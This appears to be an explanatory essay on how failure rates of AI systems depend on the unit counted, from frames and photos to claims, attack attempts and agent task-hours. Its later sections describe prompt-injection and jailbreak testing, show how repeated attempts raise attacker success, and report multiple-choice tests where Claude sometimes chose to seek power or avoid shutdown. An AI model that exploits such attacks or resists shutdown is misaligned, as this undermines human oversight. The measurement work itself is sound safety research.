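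Dalla Corte calls independence a strong assumption and leaves the hourly conversion out of his main method, suggesting it for later work. In assessing the runway system, he lists correlation between consecutive errors as a source of uncertainty that developers should analyze. He also considers running several networks in parallel and letting them vote. If three networks each err with probability 0.001 and their errors are independent, two will err on the same input with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶, but he warns that this estimate may be optimistic if the networks are highly correlated. He doubts whether limits designed for random hardware failures are suitable for AI at all.

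*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the failure probability of an emergency braking system from the probability that its detector misses an object in one image. It treats the images like redundant components that each fail at random with the same probability, and applies the binomial formula to the number of misses. The paper also notes that the network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same response. The network is also stateless, meaning that its response depends only on the current image. All the randomness therefore comes from which images arrive. Statelessness prevents an error from spreading through the network's memory, but the network can still miss the same badly lit obstacle in ten similar images. In a chat model, errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, because earlier answers are part of its input.

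Even with better statistics on frames, an excessive error on an image may not be the event that matters. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) examines TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. Some images with large errors did no harm, while some with small errors started a chain of events that took the aircraft off the runway. A later study of the same network, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), suggests that the planning software can compensate for some of the vision errors. It also includes a scene that leads to failure by day but not by night, when the runway lights help the network estimate the aircraft's position. Multiplying an error rate per image by the number of images would therefore count harmless errors and overlook harmful ones.

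Developers can avoid part of the conversion by choosing a unit closer to the system's function. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets its requirements per approach to the runway, so flight length doesn't matter: 10⁻⁹ for a wrong pitch angle, 10⁻⁷ for a wrong latitude and 10⁻⁴ for failing to detect the runway. Developers must still convert from approaches to frames, which can change the figure greatly. Suppose an approach lasts two minutes at ten frames a second, or 1,200 frames. If missing the runway in one frame counted as a failure, a miss rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per frame would be low enough whether or not the misses were independent. If the system failed only by missing the runway in every frame, it could miss in 99 percent of frames if the misses were independent, but in no more than 0.01 percent if they always occurred together.

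*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that aviation still has no certification process for AI-based systems. EASA has published objectives without prescribing how developers should meet them, and a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due to first appear in 2026.

### From photos to account-years

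In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse in users' online photo libraries. Its designers had measured errors per photo, but they wanted to avoid falsely accusing an account's owner. They converted the per-photo error rate into a per-account rate using a threshold for how many photos had to match before an account was flagged.

The user's device would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The cryptography prevented Apple from reading any matches until an account had enough of them. Staff would then look at the matching photos before reporting anyone. Forsyth, a computer vision researcher to whom Apple had shown its test results, wrote in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021) that "a single false positive does not result in an alert."

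Apple (2021), in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, reports 3 false matches among 100 million harmless photographs and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. Apple then assumed a much worse rate of one false match in a million photos. It describes this margin as two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only 33 times the measured one. It also assumed a photo library larger than the largest in existence. Under these assumptions, it calculated that a threshold of 30 matches would keep the probability of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion.

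For a library of n photos and a false match rate of p per photo, the calculation under independence is

P(account wrongly flagged) = P(at least 30 false matches in n photos)

with the number of matches following a binomial distribution. Apple did not publish n. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a blog post on the design, points out that the other figures determine it, but leaves the sum undone. With p at one in a million, a threshold of 30 and a result of one in a trillion, n comes to about six million photos. Such a library would contain six false matches on average, and reaching 30 by chance would be extraordinarily unlikely. At the false match rate that Apple actually measured, the probability would be around 10⁻⁵⁵, a number that says more about the formula than about photographs.

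People take many pictures of the same thing, and the fingerprint was designed to give visually similar images the same value, so that cropping or resizing a picture would not hide it. If one photo falsely matches, its near-copies are likely to match too. Suppose a library contains 30 photos so alike that they share a fingerprint, and each counts toward the threshold. The chance that all 30 falsely match is then the same as the chance for one photo, which is one in a million on Apple's cautious assumption. That is a million times the stated limit for the account. The margin assumed in p does not correct for this dependence. The match would still have to pass a second, independent fingerprint check on Apple's servers and a review by staff before anyone was accused.

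Requiring several matches makes false alarms rarer but missed cases more common. Forsyth describes the rate at which the system would miss known abuse images as moderate, and expects it to catch almost anyone who stored many of them. But someone who stored fewer than 30 would never reach the threshold, however accurate the matching was.

Apple's two documents state the probability of wrongly flagging an account in different units. The review of the threat model gives one in a trillion for a given account, with no time period. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives less than one in a trillion accounts per year. If the first figure covers an account's entire library, the yearly claim follows, because the probability of a false flag in one year cannot exceed the probability over the account's whole life. A yearly risk of one in a trillion does not imply the same lifetime risk,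 since over 20 years it can add up to as much as 20 in a trillion. For a hypothetical one billion accounts, the yearly figure amounts to one wrongly flagged account in a thousand years.

This arithmetic doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Educated Guesswork describes Apple's procedure as fairly reasonable as long as nobody is trying to defeat it. An attacker who knows the fingerprint of an abuse image might construct an innocent-looking picture with the same fingerprint, and could then send 30 such pictures to a victim. The false match rate for ordinary photos doesn't predict how often that would happen. Apple intended the second fingerprint check as a defense, but according to Educated Guesswork, it would work only if its method stayed secret.

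The account-level rate was never tested in use. Apple paused the plan in early September 2021, as NetFamilyNews noted at the time, and later abandoned it, according to a 2023 update to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*.

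## Tests of chat models: errors per token, claim, response and attack attempt

A written answer can be divided in several ways. Testers of chat models count errors per token, per factual claim or per response, and when someone is trying to make the model fail, they also count per attempt. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists responses, conversations, tasks, tokens and hours as possible units for a language model, and warns that measures with different units are not interchangeable.

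### Why longer answers contain more errors

A rate per token has an exact denominator because the software counts tokens as the model writes them. However, an error is seldom confined to a single token.

A claim is a statement that someone can check by itself, such as a date or a name. The error rate per claim indicates how far a reader can trust any single statement, but it depends on how finely the tester splits the text. "The company opened its Vienna office in 1990" can count as one claim or two, so if only the year is wrong, the error rate is 1 in 1 or 1 in 2.

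The rate per response matters most to people who use an answer as a whole, for example by forwarding a summary to a client. It rises with the length of the response even if the claims in longer responses are just as reliable. Suppose a model gets 2 percent of its claims wrong, independently of one another. About 10 percent of its responses contain an error if they make 5 claims each, 33 percent if they make 20, and 64 percent if they make 50. The rate rises more slowly if errors cluster in the same responses.

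A developer can therefore lower the error rate per response by training the model to write less, or lower the error rate per claim by having it add statements that are hard to get wrong, without making the original claims more reliable.

### The argument that long answers must fail

Chat models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they write one token at a time and each new token depends on the ones before it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that this dooms them on long outputs. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, restate his argument in order to dispute it. If every token has the same independent probability e of being an error, and a single error spoils the answer, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

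P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time. That falls to 1.8 percent at 400 tokens and 0.004 percent at 1,000. For a 400-token answer to be correct 99 percent of the time, the error rate would have to be about 0.0025 percent per token.

A single measurement cannot refute this formula, because some value of e will fit any observed failure rate. For example, if 4.8 percent of 400-token responses contain a serious error, e is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The formula can be tested only by using the same e to predict the failure rate at another length. At 4,000 tokens, 39 percent of responses would contain a serious error.

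Arbuzov and colleagues reply that tokens differ. They call a token *key* if getting it right depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge, as with a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. With k key tokens and a separate error rate for each kind, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They cite research in which about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. How much this improves accuracy on long texts depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. The next table uses an invented model with a 1 percent error rate on key tokens and none on the others. In every row but the first, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and is correct 40 percent of the time.

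| How key tokens increase with length | Key tokens in a text of 10,000 | Probability that the text is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every token is key (the original argument) | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| Not at all beyond 90 | 90 | 40% |

If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the probability still declines exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. The reply works well only if k grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, reasoning that even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical decisions. They also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, which would put real texts in the second row. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark, so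 their curves are based on supporting evidence and not fitted to data.

Their second objection is that token errors are not independent. A wrong key token can commit the model to a false premise, and the text that follows is then fluent and consistent but wrong. Because errors cluster in such answers, fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives direct evidence that errors depend on earlier output. Two models tended to get the last digit of an answer wrong when they generated the whole number, but their accuracy and confidence on that digit increased when the testers supplied the correct earlier digits. The probability of error was therefore not constant in this case. One suggested explanation is that a wrong digit changes the model's internal state in a way that makes further wrong digits more likely.

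*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends a version of the original worry, arguing that an early mistake may spread through the rest of a model's reasoning because the model cannot take back a token it has written. To measure the problem, the paper adds up the gaps in log-probability between each token the model wrote and the one it gave the highest probability. This sum grows with length, but it also counts departures from the most probable token that aren't errors, such as harmless synonyms.

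Models can also correct a mistake later in the text without deleting it. If a model corrects a share r of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. If e is 1 percent and the model corrects nine out of ten errors, a 100-token text ends up correct 90 percent of the time and a 1,000-token text 37 percent of the time. Correcting a fixed share of errors therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

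Reasoning models do much of this correction in a long hidden text that they write before answering, and a tester has to decide whether to count its tokens. Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 400 tokens of answer for each question, and 5 percent of its answers are wrong. It then gives 12.5 wrong answers per 100,000 answer tokens, but about 1.1 per 100,000 tokens if the reasoning is counted too.

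Arbuzov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model solved each problem in a set of school mathematics questions several times. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, which they argue could not happen if errors compounded uniformly. But even if compounding errors left each attempt with only a 40 percent chance of being right, the right answer would still win the vote if the wrong attempts were scattered over many different answers. The experiment shows that wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, but gives little evidence about which tokens cause them.

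*The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which continues the work of Arbuzov and colleagues, argues that errors are repetitive as well as sparse. It cites a collection of 304,865 errors by 15 models on four sets of mathematics word problems, in which the kinds of error depended systematically on the dataset. Taking a majority vote across attempts cannot remove a mistake that recurs on every attempt. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors to imprecision in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects relevant earlier tokens, when a task contains many similar tokens. A formula based on this idea matched the observed error rates of DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini models in several cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm to follow. If this explanation is right, an error rate per token measured on one kind of task may not apply to a different kind of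 task of the same length.

### Claims and responses in OpenAI's tests

Developers mostly measure factual errors per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5, gives both rates for four models. OpenAI ran the models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. Another language model with web access then checked the responses for factual errors. People who independently assessed claims extracted by this grader agreed with it 75 percent of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it tended to side with the grader.

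The two rates differ in their numerators as well as their denominators. A claim counts as wrong if it contains a minor or major error, but a response counts as wrong only if it contains at least one major error. OpenAI's chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows the following values.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
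|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The improvement is larger per response than per claim. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking has 65 percent fewer errors per claim and 78 percent fewer responses with a major error. For gpt-5-main, the reductions from GPT-4o are 26 and 44 percent.

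Shorter answers account for part of this difference. If the error rates are averages over all claims, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and got 1.12 of them wrong, while gpt-5-thinking made 7.5 and got 0.34 wrong. Wrong claims per response therefore fell by 70 percent, slightly more than the error rate per claim. The remaining gap between 70 and 78 percent must come from a smaller share of major errors or from wrong claims being concentrated in fewer responses, and the published figures do not separate the two.

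Assuming that errors are independent can also greatly overstate the share of seriously flawed responses. With 8.8 claims per response and 12.7 percent of them wrong, about 70 percent of o3's responses would contain an error if errors were independent, but only 22 percent contained a major one. The estimate is about three times the actual share because it includes minor errors, because errors cluster in the same responses, or both.

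In a test with one short answer per question, each answer is one claim, but the tester still has to decide how to count questions the model declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 75 percent of questions wrongly and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, 26 percent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that the older model declined 1 percent of the questions and the newer one 52 percent. The older model therefore got 76 percent of its attempted answers wrong, and the newer one 54 percent. The error rate fell by 65 percent per question but by only 29 percent per attempted answer. Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. That helps someone who can look elsewhere, but the share of questions answered correctly also fell from 24 to 22 percent.

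Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the error rate per claim fell by a larger proportion than the rate per response, unlike the pattern for GPT-5. Aigazine, a news site, reports from the GPT-5.2 system card that GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5 percent of claims wrong and made a major error in 8.8 percent of responses. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 0.8 and 5.8 percent.

The same report gives GPT-5 Thinking rates of 1.1 percent per claim and 7.3 percent per response. In August 2025, OpenAI had reported 4.5 percent per claim and 4.8 percent per response. The newer claim rate is about a quarter of the earlier one, but the response rate is about 50 percent higher, probably because the prompts, the grader or the method of splitting claims changed. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one system card than across several.

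The gap between the units was widest for GPT-5.5. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct but responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of claims per response. The first figure presumably means that the error rate per claim fell by 23 percent, since the probability of being correct cannot rise by 23 percent if it is already above 81 percent.

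| Newer and older model | Change in errors per claim | Change in responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | −26% | −44% (major errors) |
| gpt-5-thinking and o3 | −65% | −78% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking | −47% | −34% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | −23% | −3% (any error) |

The choice of conversations may have contributed to the last result. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. When most responses already contain an error, reducing the error rate per claim tends to have a much smaller effect on the share of responses with errors. Suppose a hypothetical model makes 10 claims per response and gets 20 percent of them wrong, so that 89 percent of responses contain an error. A 23 percent cut in the error rate per claim lowers that share to 81 percent, a reduction of only 9 percent. If the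 new model also writes longer responses, with 12 claims instead of 10, the reduction is only 3 percent.

The next two flagship system cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), give no error rate per claim in their factuality sections. Both again use conversations that users had flagged, and report how often the response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. Without claim counts, a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from making fewer statements rather than more reliable ones.

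OpenAI does correct for length where longer answers would raise a model's score. In HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, graders score each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction widened Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 from 6.9 to 8.7 points, because Sol's answers were shorter.

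### When someone is trying to cause the failure

The choice of inputs can change a failure rate more than the choice of unit. On a set of difficult conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy on sexual content 5.2 percent of the time. OpenAI also had the model rewrite the last response in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and estimates a rate of 0.07 percent there. The difficult set consists of cases that earlier models had handled badly, so OpenAI warns that error rates on it do not represent normal use.

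A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is no evidence of a low failure rate under attack, because attackers look for the worst inputs. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Such a fault hardly matters to ordinary users, but someone who knows which input triggers it can cause the failure every day.

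One kind of attack, *prompt injection*, puts hostile instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks per query, up from 96.23 percent. Successful attacks therefore fell from 37.7 to 2.1 per thousand queries, a factor of 18. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks. It estimated the probability that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the harmful behaviors it tested. This probability was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra, a factor of about three.

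The two tests used different attacks, so units alone do not explain the difference between the ratios of 18 and three. But allowing more attempts shrinks such a ratio. The next table shows this by applying the formula for independent uses to the two rates from OpenAI's internal test.

| Attempts allowed | Probability of at least one success at 37.7 per thousand | At 2.1 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
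| 1 | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| 15 | 44% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

An attacker with one attempt is 18 times less likely to succeed against the more robust model, but an attacker with a thousand attempts is almost as likely to succeed against it as against the less robust one. A success rate after k attempts is therefore meaningless unless k is stated. The rate per query doesn't show whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

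Attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt on a scenario had the same outcome, an attacker would gain nothing by persisting. By the bounds for clustered failures, an 8.5 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is compatible with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 0.57 to 8.5 percent. Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 15 attempts show how much an attacker gains by persisting.

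For *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get help that the model has learned to refuse, an attempt may be one prompt or a whole conversation. OpenAI tests Astra with both. In the conversational test, the attacker adapts to the model's answers and has a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. The grader's mistakes accumulate over attempts just as the model's do. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand (an invented rate), a perfectly safe model would appear to fail about 10 percent of the time at a budget of 100. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI expected results to vary more at high budgets because neither the model nor the grader can make a mistake on any attempt.

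In the test with single prompts, OpenAI used attacks designed to work on its earlier models, and expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra for that reason. Part of the measured improvement per attempt is therefore due to the choice of attacks. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model whose output it had not used for training, to check that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's style. Both jailbreak tests leave out the deployed service's additional filters, so their rates apply to the model alone.

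A rate per hour of expert work would instead measure how much effort an attack takes. At 2.1 successes per thousand attempts and a hypothetical 20 attempts an hour, a tester would succeed about once in 24 hours. But experts learn from failed attempts and can reuse a working jailbreak with almost no effort. The time to the first success is therefore more informative than an average over the whole period, which depends on how long the tester continues after that success.

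OpenAI reports that before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one processor, to search automatically for *universal* jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The card's introduction omits the number of jailbreaks found, so it describes the scale of the search but not a failure rate. There is also no obvious way to convert GPU-hours into hours of work by a skilled person, whose choice of what to try next matters as much as the number of attempts.

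### Forecasting the worst query

A developer usually tests a few thousand queries before releasing a model that will answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A chat model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that once produced a harmless answer can later produce a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it by sampling many answers to the query or, for one specific answer, by calculating its probability directly from the model. Even when a test produces no harmful answers, these probabilities can show that some queries came closer to failure than others.

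The method extrapolates from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, they lie close to a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Along the line, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n increases tenfold.

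The first two rows of the next table come from an invented test of 1,000 queries. −log Q falls from 10 in the first row to 8 in the second, a factor of 0.8, and the forecast continues at the same rate.

| One query in | −log Q | Elicitation probability Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | Test |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.006 | Forecast |
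| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

No query in this test has a failure probability much above 1 in 1,000, if above it at all, but a deployment with a million queries would be expected to include one that fails about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which matters if an attacker can find that query and repeat it. The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once, which equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This formula allows p to differ between queries, unlike the formula with a constant p.

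To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on much larger sets, up to 90,000 queries for the worst-query risk. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the most extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

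| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by far more. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, the share within a factor of ten was 86 percent. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, which gives the developer false confidence.

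These results concern the probability of one specific harmful text, but a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75 percent of cases the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

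The method also worked without hostile users. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its purpose. With these prompts, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

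All these checks cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Extending the line from a thousand queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and checking the result by simulating a real billion-query deployment was too expensive. The line is also based on ten queries, so a different random test set can shift it noticeably.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this for ordinary users by testing on past conversations. But an attacker who rewrites each query after seeing the last refusal changes the distribution during the attack, and the experiments did not include such attackers.

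## Tests of agents: failures per step, per task and per hour of human work

Testers of AI agents usually report the share of runs that fail. That share applies to the jobs they tested, so a customer whose jobs are ten times as long needs a different figure. If agents failed at a constant rate in some unit, such as once in 500 steps, the customer could calculate that figure from the length of the jobs, as an airline multiplies an hourly failure rate by the length of a flight. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible units. Researchers have looked for a constant rate mainly in two units, the agent's steps and the time a human would need for the same job.

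### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human takes to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

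Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results and reads off the point where it crosses 50 percent. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. For OpenAI's o3 model, h was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Some models have since passed 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, leaves those models out of its trend line, following METR's own rule.

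The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work. *The Customer Is the Builder* points out that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes might finish a one-hour task in five minutes or take all night. Converting a failure rate per hour of human work into a rate per agent-hour therefore requires knowing the agent's speed, which the horizon does not include.

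Human time may also not measure exposure at all. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats METR's method as a form of item-response theory, which many school examinations use to estimate each pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions the pupil can answer. In METR's current set of 228 tasks, human time stands in for difficulty. On this reading, a task that takes a human longer is harder but doesn't necessarily expose the agent to risk for longer, just as a hard examination question doesn't expose a pupil to risk for longer than an easy one.

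### A constant rate per minute of human work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that human time does work like exposure. In his model an agent has a constant hazard: for every minute of human work in a task, it has the same small chance of failing, however far it has already come. The probability of success then halves with every additional h minutes,

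P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

and the 50 percent horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The hazard would be constant if a task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right, with no chance to recover from a mistake. An hour of work would then carry the same risk whether it was divided into one subtask of 60 minutes or six of ten minutes. A unit of exposure needs this property so that a single rate can cover tasks of every length. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes would fail at a rate of 0.69 per hour of human work. If it did an hour of human work in ten minutes (an invented speed), the rate would be 4.2 per agent-hour.

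The model also converts a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. The ratio of the horizons at success rates p and q is ln(p) / ln(q). A 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes implies an 80 percent horizon of about 19 minutes, a 90 percent horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 52 seconds. Adding another nine to the success rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original trend, agents need about two more years of progress to add each nine on tasks of the same length.

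Ord tested the model mainly by drawing his curves over METR's charts for six agents. His curves fitted about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others, although his have one adjustable parameter and METR's have two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. A constant hazard would give a ratio of 0.32, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

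Human testers did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would predict about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20 percent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord also noted that the human data combined testers of different ability, which would have a similar effect.

A forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a rival explanation. In a Bradley–Terry model, which chess ratings resemble, a player with score a beats a player with score b with probability a / (a + b). If the agent's score is its horizon h and the task's score is its human time t, the probability that the agent "beats" the task is

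P(success) = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t / h)

This is METR's curve with a slope of 1, which makes the 80 percent horizon a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, close to what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The two explanations give different predictions for long tasks. Suppose an agent has a horizon of one working day. Under a constant hazard, it completes a two-day task 25 percent of the time, the same as two separate one-day tasks in a row. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it completes the two-day task 33 percent of the time, because the formula treats the task as a single, harder opponent. If the Bradley–Terry formula is right, adding up the risk of each hour does not give the risk of a long task.

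### Falling hazard, or a mixture of tasks

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose hazard changes with age:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / h)^κ)

If the shape κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard rises with time if κ is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, as in a product whose defects mostly show up early. Hamilton got κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans.

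Every agent came out below 1, which persuaded Ord to abandon his own model. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. The curves agree near the 50 percent horizon, where the data are, but diverge quickly on shorter and longer tasks. The next table compares them for a hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

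| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, log-logistic with slope 1 | Longest task, Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 9 hours | 7.4 hours |

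The log-logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord thinks the Weibull is more plausible a priori. The fitted Weibull's 99 percent horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic one. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99 percent reliability. The human fit supports his caution, because its shape of 0.37 implies that a person with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has a 99 percent horizon of 0.04 seconds, which is too short to take literally.

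A curve of this kind can fall even if the hazard stays constant during every task. The curve comes from different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder than others that take people equally long. In an invented example, suppose that every task has a constant hazard, and that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

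| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | Almost 0 | 25% |

In the last column, 27 percent of runs fail within the first 15 minutes of human work. Near four hours, only 4 percent of the remaining runs fail within another 15 minutes. The hazard appears to drop sharply only because almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Ord described this effect in a footnote in 2025.

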